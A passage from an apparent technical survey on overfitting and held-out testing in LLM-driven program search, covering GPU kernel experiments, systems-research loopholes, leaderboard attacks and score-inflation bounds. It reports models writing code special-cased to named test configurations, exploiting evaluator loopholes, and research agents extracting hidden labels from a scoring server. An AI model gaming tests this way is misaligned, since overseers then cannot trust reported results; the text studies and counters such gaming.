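A graphics processor runs thousands of copies of a kernel at once, and each copy typically computes one element of the output. A kernel's speed depends partly on whether its data fit in the processor's fastest memory, so a version tuned for one problem size can be slow at another.

Gallego used ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating heat flow or the gravity between many bodies, and twelve from cryptography, such as hashing. The models had to write the kernels in Metal, Apple's language for graphics processors. Few examples of these tasks exist in Metal, so the models could not simply copy a known solution.

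Each task came with a working starter kernel and three configurations for the search. Gallego held out a fourth configuration, which had a new size, new mathematical parameters or data with a different statistical distribution. For a simulation of magnetism, for example, the search used grids with 256, 1,024 and 2,048 points along each edge, and the final test used 1,536.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks in separate runs of 10 to 15 rounds, and 65 runs finished. The runs used the single-incumbent loop described earlier. Here the loop also prompted the model to stop making small edits and try a different structure if three correct attempts in a row came within 15% of the incumbent's score without beating it. The evaluator ran the held-out configuration once, on the final kernel.

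A run counted as a win if its final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starter on the tested configurations. A win transferred if the kernel was also correct and at least 5% faster on the held-out configuration. Of 53 wins, 16 (30%) failed to transfer: 9 of 32 in cryptography and 7 of 21 in scientific computing.

The 5% threshold is lenient. Opus's kernel for adding points to buckets still counts as a transfer, although its eightfold speed-up shrank to 18% on the held-out data. The 30% therefore includes only kernels that lost almost all of their speed-up.

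Many gains survived large changes between the search and the final test. In one task, the kernel multiplies points on an elliptic curve, and the final test used a different curve. Opus's kernel read everything about the curve from its inputs, and its speed-up was 2.70-fold in the search and 2.71-fold on the new curve.

### Why gains disappeared

Gallego assigned a cause to each of the 16 failures, and to four kernels that passed only after the task description named the held-out configuration. Speeds in the table are multiples of the starter kernel's speed.

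| Cause | Kernels | Example | Tested configurations | Held-out configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tested configurations got fast code | 9 | Opus, one round of a "sumcheck" proof | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Code that never ran in the search was wrong | 2 | Gemini, a proof about table lookups | 36.5 | Wrong outputs |
| The method suited the sizes or statistics of the test data | 3 | Opus, simulation of magnetism | 1.13 | 0.94 |
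| The starter was already near the hardware's limit | 2 | Gemini, a number-theoretic transform | 1.40 | 1.01 |
| The kernel had special code for a held-out configuration named in the task | 4 | Gemini, hashing | 10.4 | 15.7 (passed) |

#### Fast code for the tested configurations

In the sumcheck kernel described earlier, *d* is the number of functions that the kernel multiplies together before adding up the results over many points. The search's tests used only *d* = 2, and Opus added a fast branch for that value. The held-out configuration had *d* = 3, so it went through a general loop that Opus had not tuned.

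The branch may not explain the whole loss, because the held-out configuration also used a different prime field, the number system in which the arithmetic takes place. When Gallego repeated the run, Opus wrote a kernel with no branch on *d* that was 5.3 times as fast in the search and again fell to about 0.89 on the held-out configuration. This time, Opus had sped up multiplication only in the field used in the search. In further tests, the kernel ran at 3.7 to 11 times the starter's speed in that field and 0.85 to 1.17 times in the new one. A held-out configuration that changes two things at once can reveal a failure without showing which change caused it. A second one that changed only *d* would have shown whether the branch explained the whole loss in the first run.

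Another kernel lost its speedup on the held-out configuration, even though its code didn't branch on the configuration. The task was a kind of multiplication used in encryption, and Opus rewrote a shared subroutine to use a 16-entry table. The tested configurations needed three copies of the subroutine in each thread (one running copy of the kernel), and the kernel's speed doubled. The held-out configuration used larger numbers and needed 15 copies. The tables no longer fitted in the processor's registers, its fastest storage, and the kernel slowed to 0.34 times the starter's speed. Opus never mentioned the larger numbers in ten rounds of reasoning.

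Gallego calls this fingerprinting, because the kernel's speed depends on the configuration. Overfitting seems a better description, since the code never checks which configuration is running, and an engineer who could measure only the tested cases could have made the same change.

#### Mistakes in code that never ran

Two kernels gave wrong outputs on the held-out configuration. The lookup task can use either of two prime fields, and the search tested only one. Gemini wrote code for both, but in the code for the untested field, a constant of about nine billion was off by 5. The search never ran that code, so the error did not affect the score. GPT-5.5 used the correct constant in the same task, and its kernel was 46 times as fast as the starter in the search and 27 times as fast in the untested field.

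The other wrong kernel drew random samples in a space with 8, 16 or 32 dimensions. Opus wrote a version for each of these and sent all other cases to the 32-dimension version, which gives wrong results for the held-out case of 24 dimensions.

Gallego puts both kernels in the same broad group as the branches on tested sizes. The wrong constant looks more like an ordinary bug, since Gemini had tried to support the other field. The sampling kernel fits that group better, because its fallback could not have worked for any dimension except 32.

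#### Methods that suited the test data

In the magnetism simulation, Opus's winning kernel was 4% slower than the starter on both larger tested grids. It won because the score is a geometric mean, and a large gain on the smallest grid outweighed those losses. The overall gain of 13% implies a gain of about 57% on that grid. On the held-out grid, which is closer in size to the larger ones, the kernel was 6% slower than the starter. Rejecting any kernel that was slower than the incumbent on any tested configuration would probably have kept this one from winning, without a held-out test.

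#### Harmless failures

A failure to transfer can also be harmless. Gemini's number-theoretic transform, an integer version of the Fourier transform, gained 40% overall, mostly on small inputs. On the larger held-out input, the starter already moved data about as fast as the memory allowed, so no kernel could have gained much. Gemini's version is no slower than the starter on large inputs, so users can adopt it for the gains on small ones.

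Gallego classifies 11 of the 53 wins (21%) as failing through gaming, three (6%) through overfitting and two (4%) for harmless reasons. If the multiplication kernel and the wrong constant were not counted as gaming, nine gaming cases would remain.

### Naming the held-out configuration

Three task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. One said the final test would use SHAKE128, a standard hash function. Gemini's kernel checked for that test's exact message length, block size and output length, and ran special code if all three matched. It was nearly 16 times as fast as the starter, so it passed easily. Excluding the four kernels of this kind, 33 of the 53 wins (62%) transferred.

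To measure the effect of the leak, Gallego ran new searches on the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the held-out configuration removed from it, using the same tests both times. Four of the nine winning kernels contained a special branch for the configuration when the description named it, and all four branches disappeared when Gallego removed the name.

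The overall pass rate hardly changed. Seven of nine kernels passed the final test with the name in the description, and eight of nine without it. In two of the tasks every kernel passed either way, because the held-out case relies on the same core computation as the tested ones and a general speed-up carries over. The third task, a transform from the Kyber encryption standard, uses a different modulus (the number at which its arithmetic wraps around) in the final test:

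| Model | Named: tested | Named: held-out | Removed: tested | Removed: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.41 | Wrong outputs | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.17 | 0.54 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.90 | 2.31 | 2.95 | 0.68 |

Gallego concludes that GPT-5.5 passed the Kyber test only because it knew the second modulus. The evidence is weak, because the other two models did much better when the description omitted the modulus, and knowing it is unlikely to have hurt them that much. In the main experiment, where the description also gave the modulus, both had passed, at 2.21 and 3.96 times the starter's speed. Results on this task thus vary about as much between identical runs as between the two descriptions. The experiment shows clearly that naming a configuration leads models to write code for it, but nine pairs of runs are too few to show how much the leak raises the pass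 rate.

Removing the name does not help if a model can guess the configuration. In a task that hashes a value repeatedly, GPT-5.5 wrote code for 32-byte values even without the hint, because 32 bytes is a common standard size. Here, the kernel handled every size equally well and the gain was genuine.

Gallego therefore recommends held-out configurations that a model cannot list in advance, and supports the advice with a theorem. The held-out grid of 1,536 points was harder to anticipate than a power of two would have been. GPT-5.5 had written fast code only for grids of 256, 1,024 and 2,048 points, and its kernel fell to 0.88 times the starter's speed on the held-out grid.

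### Why the final test must measure speed

All nine kernels with fast code only for the tested configurations gave correct outputs on the held-out configuration, but eight were slower than the starter. The three overfitted kernels also gave correct outputs. A final test that checked only correctness would have caught just the two kernels with wrong outputs among these 14 faulty ones.

The evaluator should compare a kernel's held-out speed with the starter kernel's speed on the same configuration. Comparing it with the kernel's own speed in the search would confuse poor transfer with a harder configuration. The evaluator should also record how close the starter comes to the hardware's limit. In a simulation of sound waves, both the starter and Opus's kernel reached 97% of the limit on the held-out grid, so the evaluator can tell that the failure was harmless without reading the code.

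Reading the code is still a quick first step. A text search for branches that compare a setting with a fixed number would find the special case for *d* = 2 in seconds. It would miss the multiplication kernel, which has no such branch, and would not detect the wrong constant.

### How reliable the 30% figure is

Gallego ran every search only on the Apple M1 Pro chip and, in the main experiment, ran nearly every combination of task and model only once. With 53 wins, a standard 95% interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44%. Even that interval assumes the runs are independent, but three models worked on the same tasks with the same held-out configurations.

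Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic searches, and the results confirm that individual outcomes depend on chance. One search produced nearly the same kernel as before, the sumcheck search lost its gain through a different shortcut, and the search that had produced the 0.34 result found no kernel faster than the starter in ten attempts.

Timing errors are a smaller concern. In eight repeated measurements of four starter kernels, the score varied by less than 1% for three and by about 10% for the fourth, the number-theoretic transform, so a 5% gain or loss on that kernel could be noise.

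A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the causes, so they are less certain than the speeds. It had to cite code and measurements for each, and the author reviewed the results. A second model graded 21 kernels without seeing the first model's answers and agreed on 15. Two of the six disagreements were about whether a kernel with no added branch was gamed or overfitted, and two were about whether a small slowdown was overfitting or noise. These judgements affect the division into 11, three and two, but not the count of 16 failures.

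### Search instances and test instances

Algorithm search often produces a heuristic for problems such as packing or scheduling. The evaluator scores it on one set of instances, but the heuristic may not work on others.

Some searches do not need held-out instances. When AlphaEvolve searches for a large graph with a given property, the graph itself is the result. If the checker is sound, it doesn't matter whether the program that built the graph could build another. A packing rule needs held-out instances because people will use it on items that were not in the search.

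The FunSearch and AlphaEvolve tests described earlier address different versions of this question. AlphaEvolve's rule for matrix multiplication was tested on the held-out half of one collection of matrix shapes, which shows whether the rule depends on particular shapes but not whether it will still work if typical shapes change. FunSearch's packing rule was developed on generated problems and tested on four standard collections, so its test also showed how the rule performs on problems from a different source.

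Later work on heuristics has increasingly treated that change as the main difficulty. *EoH-S* (2025) notes that a heuristic with excellent results on its training instances often fails on problems of another size or distribution. It proposes searching for a small set of complementary heuristics, so that no single one has to handle every case. *EPOCH* (Gungordu, Tursucular and colleagues, 2026) also searches for a set that jointly covers the training instances, and reports that its sets work across problem sizes.

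A set of heuristics has more freedom to fit its training instances than a single heuristic. In the extreme case, it could contain a separate heuristic for each training instance and score perfectly on all of them. Held-out instances are therefore at least as important for sets as for single heuristics. The test also has to include the method that picks a heuristic for each new problem, because reporting the set's best result on each problem assumes that the user always picks correctly.

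*EPOCH* adds another way for information to leak. During the search, it trains the language model that writes the heuristics on lessons from earlier candidates. The held-out instances must stay out of that training too, and a later search that reuses the trained model carries over what the model learned in the earlier search.

*MOSAIC* (2026) generates instances to tell two heuristics apart. For each pair, a language model writes a procedure for creating and altering instances, and an evolutionary loop keeps those on which the first heuristic loses to the second by the widest margin. The loop then runs again with the heuristics swapped. If *MOSAIC* finds no instance on which one of the heuristics wins, it treats the other as better overall. The instances it finds reveal weaknesses that an average over random problems would hide, but they cannot serve as held-out tests once the search has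 used them.

### Overfitting to workloads in systems research

Two studies from the University of California, Berkeley, applied program search to computer systems, where an instance is usually a workload, such as a recording of requests or of machine availability. In the first, Cheng and colleagues used language models to classify failures in 420 records from their searches. About a third were programs that crashed or exceeded their budget, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth or so covered all faults in programs that ran, including overfitting, reward hacking and ignored constraints. Overfitting may be more common than this suggests, because it is hard for the models to detect in a program that works on every recorded workload.

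*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the group's larger follow-up, covers ten tasks and three search systems. It recommends testing on varied workloads that include unusual cases, keeping a separate validation set, and penalising long programs to discourage hardcoded answers. A length penalty works against long tables such as the one in Codex's compiler, but does little against a short branch like the one for *d* = 2.

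#### Renting cheap machines

The group's most detailed evidence on overfitting comes from a cloud computing task. Providers rent out spare machines at a discount of 60–90% but can take them back at any time. The task is to find a policy for when to use these machines and when to pay full price, so that a job finishes by its deadline at the lowest cost. The best evolved policy saved 6% more on average than the best published one.

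The search scored candidates on a 30% sample of the recordings, but the 6% figure comes from the full set, which includes that sample. A policy that saved 20% more on the sample and nothing more on the remaining recordings would also average 6%. Reporting the other 70% separately would have required no extra testing.

Cheng and colleagues also report that policies did worse on unseen workloads when the search used only one pattern of machine availability, but the experiment they cite gives this little support. It split the recordings into 30% for the search and 70% for testing, and compared a search on all the training recordings with one on only 3% of them. The curves had similar shapes, and the evolved policy kept the same rank against two older ones. The advice to use varied workloads is still sensible, but this experiment does not show how much variety a search needs.

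In another trial on the same task, the researchers changed how much the proposer learned from each evaluation:

| Feedback to the proposer | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst cases | 13.0% |
| A detailed breakdown for every recording | 10.2% |

The researchers attribute the weaker result with full detail to overfitting. That is possible, since results for each recording make it easier to fit a program to those recordings, but a long report may also have distracted the model from the main problems. The differences may also be partly due to chance. When the researchers ran the same search on this task three times, the standard deviation of the cost was as high as 5% for some combinations of system and model.

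#### Loopholes that carry over

Held-out workloads do not expose a loophole in the evaluator if the final test uses the same evaluator. One Berkeley search looked for a program to spread work evenly over the experts, which are parts of a large language model. It found one that scored well by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Another search looked for a program to copy data between cloud regions, and found one that cut costs by 90% by leaving some of the data behind. Both tricks would also work on any new workload. The researchers closed the first loophole by requiring at least one copy of every expert. More generally, they recommend letting the proposer edit only marked parts of a program, because searches that could rewrite whole files exploited loopholes more often.

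A final test can catch such a loophole if it measures success differently from the search. A third task was to improve a team of language-model agents that write software. The search lowered a team's score for every coordination failure that a model found in the team's records. The original team solved 40% of a separate set of programming tasks, and two searches with limited freedom to change the team raised this to 47% and 53%.

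A further search could also change which agents were on the team. It removed the agent that checked the others' work, because this eliminated checking failures. The resulting team solved only 30% of the programming tasks. Scoring more records in the original way would still have favoured this team.

### A measured comparison from mobile networks

Few papers on algorithm search report scores on both the instances used in the search and a larger held-out set. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports both for programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity among services. Four services have guaranteed speeds, but their signals fade at different times and the cell cannot meet all four guarantees at once. The program must repeatedly choose which ones to meet, and any spare capacity goes to ordinary traffic.

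Each search made 64 proposals with Claude Haiku 4.5 and scored every candidate on the same 16 simulated recordings. A program's selection score was its result on the worst of the 16. The researchers kept another 200 recordings sealed until all the searches had finished, then calculated each winner's mean score on them. They ran ten searches from each starting point:

| Program | Worst of 16 search recordings | Mean of 200 held-out recordings |
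|---|---|---|
| Rule written by the researchers | 0.541 | 0.613 |
| Evolved from a simple greedy rule | 0.564 | 0.608 |
| Evolved from the researchers' rule | 0.617 | 0.677 |
| Evolved from an earlier search's winner | 0.681 | 0.712 |

Held-out scores are higher because they are means, while the search scores are worst cases, so the difference between the two columns does not measure overfitting. Comparing each evolved program with the researchers' rule within the same column is more informative. Programs evolved from that rule led it by 0.076 in the search and by 0.064 on the held-out recordings. For programs evolved from the earlier winner, the lead shrank from 0.140 to 0.099. Programs evolved from the greedy rule led by 0.023 in the search and trailed by 0.005 on the held-out recordings, but their held-out scores varied too much between searches for that small deficit to be meaningful.

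These figures suggest mild overfitting at most. The two columns use different measures, so some of the change may not come from overfitting. The researchers also used the 16 search recordings to choose the best of nine settings for their own rule, so it had a small advantage on those recordings too.

The held-out recordings also differ from the search recordings only in their random noise. In all of them, each signal fades and recovers on the same 80-step cycle. A program that counted steps to predict the next fade would do well on all 200 recordings but fail in a real network with irregular fades. Recordings with cycles of different lengths would have tested for this.

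In a simpler version of the task, with one guaranteed service, the evolved program depended closely on its simulator. It missed its speed target 2.4% of the time in the original simulation, but 79.9% of the time when the researchers made the simulated radio link 10% less efficient, because it still reserved only as much capacity as the original link needed. Changing one line of code lowered the miss rate to 2.2%.

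Before that change, the researchers also ran the program on real 5G equipment. During a long fade in the guaranteed service's signal, ordinary traffic reached 228.6 megabits per second, compared with 158.2 under the best fixed division of capacity. But they had calibrated the simulator on the same equipment, so the trial did not test how the program performs on a less efficient link.

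## How repeated use wears out a hidden test set

A held-out test set is reliable only while its results don't influence the search. If a researcher tests the winning program on it, dislikes the score, adjusts the search and tries again, the next winner depends partly on a held-out result, even if nobody has read the tests. After enough rounds, the programs can fit the held-out set much as they fit the tests used for selection.

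Adaptive data analysis is the study of how far a test result can be trusted when the thing being tested was designed using earlier results from the same data.

### Finding a pattern in random noise

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. No rule can predict such labels correctly more than half the time.

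A simulated analyst followed a common procedure for selecting attributes. It measured each attribute's correlation with the labels in the training set and again in the holdout set, and kept the attribute if both correlations had the same sign and a size of at least 0.01. A simple vote among 500 of these attributes predicted over 63% of the labels correctly in both sets, but only about 50% on new data.

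Each check reveals very little about the holdout labels. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes (5%) pass by chance, and their average correlation with the holdout labels is only about 0.015, so each alone is barely better than guessing. Together, the 500 attributes shift the vote about 7.6 units toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of √500 ≈ 22. Under a normal approximation, the vote is then correct 63% of the time.

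### Rationing the answers

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, it does the following:

1. Compute the answer on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, return the training answer.
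3. Otherwise, return the holdout answer with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The analyst learns from most answers only that the training result holds up. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the replies. With *n* holdout examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number that are overfitted grows more slowly than *n*². On the random data, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout set, although the experiment used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires.

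In a program search, the visible tests could serve as the training set. A program with stored answers would do much better on them than on the holdout tests, so each such program would use up some of the holdout's budget. A search that often produced such programs would soon have no usable holdout left.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied prediction contests, where entrants submit lists of labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Entrants can raise their score without knowing anything about the problem by submitting many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeping those that score at least 50%, and taking a majority vote of the kept lists on each label. By a normal approximation, 400 random lists are enough to get about 57% of 4,000 hidden labels right. On labels outside the hidden set, the vote is still right half the time.

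The same attack works in a program search whose tests have yes-or-no answers. A program can hash its input to get a pseudo-random answer, and different hash functions give different sets of answers. A vote among the programs that scored best will beat chance on the hidden tests, even though the proposer never had access to their inputs or outputs.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, an entrant can improve only about 20 times, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. After *k* submissions scored on *n* examples, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The voting attack can push an ordinary leaderboard's error up to the order of √(*k*/*n*), which grows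 much faster with *k*.

The protection weakens if one entrant uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same would apply to parallel agents that pool their results, so they should share a single record of the best score.

### A limit on score inflation

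Gallego applied this kind of reasoning to program search. Suppose the evaluator draws *N* tests at random and reuses them in every round. A program's measured score is its average on those tests, and its true score is its average over all the tests that could have been drawn. With probability at least 1 − *β*, no program in the search has a measured score more than *r* above its true score, where

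*r* = *B* √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / (2*N*) )

Here *B* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on one test, and *k* is the total number of bits of feedback the proposer receives. A yes-or-no answer is one bit.

To see why, suppose we fix any random choices the proposer makes and list every course the search could take before drawing the tests. The proposer's first program is fixed. Its second depends on whether the first answer was yes or no, so there are two possibilities for the second program, four for the third, and so on. Ten rounds give 1,023 possible proposals, or 1,024 programs with the starting one. In general there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹, and the real search can only visit programs on this list.

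Because the list exists before the tests do, the usual statistics for random samples apply to each program on it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that a given program scores at least *r* too high is at most e^(−2*Nr*²/*B*²). Multiplying this by 2ᵏ⁺¹ gives a limit on the chance that at least one program on the list scores that much too high. Setting that limit equal to *β* and solving for *r* gives the formula.

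Gallego's kernel searches used three configurations. For ten rounds with one bit each and *β* = 0.05, the formula gives

*r* = *B* √((11 × 0.693 + 2.996) / 6) ≈ 1.33*B*

This bound is uninformative, because no score can be wrong by more than the full range *B*. Reducing *r* to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations, compared with 150 for a single program chosen without any feedback from the tests. Each bit of feedback adds about 35 configurations.

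In the actual searches, the evaluator returned much more than one bit per round. At 64 bits for each of three speeds, ten rounds give 1,920 bits, which raises *r* to 14.9*B*. Gallego calculates that 67,000 configurations would reduce *r* to 0.1*B*, but this assumes that the feedback stays at 1,920 bits. If the evaluator reported a separate speed for every configuration, the feedback would grow as fast as the test set, and no number of configurations would be enough to certify the score with this formula.

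The formula gives a guarantee but doesn't predict how much a program has overfit. When *r* is large, the measured score cannot rule out severe overfitting, though the program may still be good. The formula also assumes randomly drawn tests, whereas Gallego picked the three configurations by hand.

### Raising the score without improving the program

Gallego describes an attack showing that the formula's limit on leakage cannot be much lower in general, even if the evaluator returns only whether one program scored at least as high as another.

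The attack needs programs that can tell which of *m* equally likely groups a test belongs to, for example by its size. It also needs programs that can do better or worse than a baseline on a chosen group by the same amount, *σ*. It works like this:

1. Arrange the groups in pairs.
2. For each pair, write a program that does better on the first group, worse on the second and the same as the baseline elsewhere.
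3. Ask whether this program scores at least as high as the baseline. The answer shows which of the two groups has more tests in the hidden set.
4. Write a final program that does better on the larger group in every pair and worse on the smaller one.

The final program's true score equals the baseline's because all groups are equally common outside the test set, so the gains and losses cancel out. Its measured score is higher on average by at least (*σ*/8)√(*m*/*N*).

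With 48 tests in 12 groups, the attack needs six comparisons. Each pair of groups contains eight tests on average, and the two groups typically differ by a little over two. In Gallego's simulation, exploiting these differences raises the measured score by about 14 points out of 100 if *σ* is half the score range. The theorem guarantees an average gain of three points. For the same six bits, the formula for *r* allows a gain of up to 29 points at 95% confidence.

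Speeding up one size often slows down another. A search that accepts such trade-offs whenever the average rises is doing something similar to deliberately making a program worse on some tests, which a normal search would not do.

### Short menus and wide ranges

The attack depends on the program recognising the tests. Gallego considers programs that check for particular configurations, with branches such as "if the modulus is 3329". The attack works at full strength when the possible tests form a short public list. Only a few moduli are in common use in this kind of cryptography, so a program can have a branch for each.

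Now suppose the tests come from a vast range in which no configuration has a probability above *μ*. A program that names *L* configurations is like someone holding *L* tickets in a very large lottery. Gallego proves that its measured score exceeds its true score by at most

2*σL* √(*μ*/*N*)

on average. With 2,048 tests, 128 named sizes and no size more likely than 1 in 100,000, this is 0.018*σ*. When the 128 configurations make up the whole menu, the attack gains about 0.14*σ* in simulation, roughly eight times as much.

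The proof assumes the named configurations are fixed before the evaluator draws the tests. If the proposer can find out which sizes the evaluator drew, it can name exactly those, however wide the range. It can find them without reading the tests, because a program that is faster only on sizes below 50,000 will beat the baseline if at least one tested size is below 50,000. By repeatedly halving the range this way, the proposer can locate a tested size among 100,000 possibilities in about 17 comparisons.

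Programs that use ranges can also get around the theorem more directly, by dividing the whole range into equally likely intervals and treating each interval as a group, which restores the original attack. In Gallego's simulation with 25,600 possible values, this inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming individual values did. A wide range of sizes also doesn't stop a program from exploiting the statistics of the data, as the kernels tuned to evenly filled buckets did. Gallego therefore recommends changing the data distribution in the final test too.

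### What fresh inputs change

If the evaluator draws new tests in every round, the proposer has to commit to each program before its tests exist. There is then no need to count every course the search might have taken, only the *T* programs it actually tested, and the limit becomes

*r* = *B* √( ln(*T*/*β*) / (2*N*) )

where *N* is now the number of tests in each round. The numbers of tests that guarantee *r* = 0.1*B* with 95% confidence are approximately:

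| Rounds | Fixed set, one bit of feedback per round | Fresh tests, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 530 | 265 |
| 100 | 3,650 | 380 |
| 1,000 | 34,800 | 495 |

A thousand rounds would use 495,000 fresh tests. Writing that many by hand is impractical, but a generator can produce them easily. The search also runs fewer tests overall, because with a fixed set it would have to run all 34,800 in every round.

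The formula no longer includes *k*, the amount of feedback, so detailed reports of failed inputs do not weaken the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only tests from the same generator, so with KernelBench's generator, the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged would still have a perfect true score.

### Why reuse often does little harm

The attacks show what can happen in the worst case, but ordinary reuse is often much less damaging. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a real contest on predicting photo quality. The public scores, based on 3,600 examples, differed from the private scores, based on another 8,400, by no more than normal sampling error. Replacing the ordinary leaderboard with the Ladder hardly changed the ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest that people are in effect already following the Ladder if they use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt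 is clearly better than their best.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) offer another explanation, that successful methods can usually be described very briefly. They had Claude agents develop machine-learning models on eight datasets, using scores from a hidden validation set. Another agent summarised each method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, given only this summary and the training data, largely reproduced the original performance. A summary that short can contain little information about the peculiarities of a validation set.

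In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each model beat the best so far. They did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues also calculated a tighter limit for this kind of feedback. Suppose seven of 50 submissions are improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six. That amounts to about 24 bits, roughly half the 50 bits given by counting one bit per submission.

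The agents overfitted when the researchers gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. The summary test caught every overfitted checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

A program search could use the same check on its winner. A long table of stored answers would not fit into 32 tokens, so a new agent could not reproduce the score of a winner that relied on one. But a shortcut such as "use the fast method when *d* = 2" would fit, so the check would not detect it.

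### Research agents and a held-out metric

In 2026, agents doing alignment research exploited a hidden test set in several of these ways. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. They measured the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, and scored each method by the share of that gap it closed. On a task about which chat responses people prefer, the agents reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods.

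The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' working environment. The agents could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked, and it returned a score each time. Some agents used these scores to extract labels. For each of the five test examples they were least sure about, they submitted the two possible labels in turn, left all other predictions unchanged, and saw which scored higher. A Ladder with a margin of one percentage point would have blocked this method on any test set with more than 100 examples, because changing one label changes the accuracy by less than the margin.

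In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Selecting models this way fits them to the test set, even without knowledge of individual labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set.

Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks.

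The high score was not all overfitting. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, retuning only the settings. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, while the other worked only on mathematics. In a trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, one leading method raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise.

In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents received scores on several benchmarks for each problem, but never learned that there was also a held-out benchmark. Because the researchers used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they called it a validation set for that choice and tested the chosen method with a separate series of simulated conversations.

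The agents still tried to exploit the scores they could see. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those an agent had re-run the same model hoping for a luckier result. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. Even without cheating, selection inflated the visible score of the best method, because it was chosen as the highest scorer of about 150.

### Keeping a held-out set useful

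Choosing a few finalists before looking at any held-out scores reduces the number of tests needed. By the same calculation as before, 150 tests are enough to measure one finalist to within 0.1*B*, 230 are enough for five, and 345 are enough for 50. If someone instead tests 50 programs one after another and uses each yes-or-no result to guide the next, the same guarantee takes about 1,900 tests. When the held-out scores decide which finalist wins, a further test set gives an unbiased score for the winner.

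Researchers who have seen a held-out score should not return to the search with the same tests. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searched for ways to make coding agents cheaper to run, followed this rule. The researchers froze each candidate before the held-out evaluation and rejected any that failed, without further optimisation. The rule applies to people as well as to the search program, because a researcher who sees a poor result and rewrites the prompt passes information from the held-out tests into the next search.

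A hidden test set should be retired after too many queries. For a set of 1,000 random tests, the formula guarantees an accuracy of 0.1*B* for only about 23 yes-or-no answers. A retired set can still supply visible tests. If a generator produces the tests, replacing the set requires only a new secret seed.

When new tests are expensive, a stricter acceptance rule can make a fixed set last longer. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REUSE, in which the proposer is told only which candidate was accepted, if any. The method divides a permitted error rate, such as 5%, among the histories of acceptances that could have led to the current comparison. With eight candidates per round, there are 310,464 possible histories with two acceptances before round 100. The evidence required for another acceptance therefore rises steeply as the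 search goes on.

The researchers tested REUSE in searches for better classifiers of forest cover, with 200 rounds per search and 30 searches per method. With 2,000 reused test examples, simply accepting the best-scoring candidate led to about 390 acceptances, 75 of which brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 96 candidates, all of them real improvements. The final classifiers improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm.

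A simpler correction, which divided the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false acceptances but gained only 2.35 points. REUSE's advantage is puzzling because for most of the search it requires much stronger evidence than the simpler correction. The difference may come from how the candidates were chosen before the test.

A held-out set is safest if it does not exist until the search ends. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes an agent that searched for better ways to combine economic forecasts. The researchers assembled the held-out data, covering 2017 to 2025, only after the agent had finished, so its working directory contained no held-out data during the search. Because those years had already passed, an agent with internet access could still have downloaded the figures, and the researchers suggest cutting off that access during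 the search.
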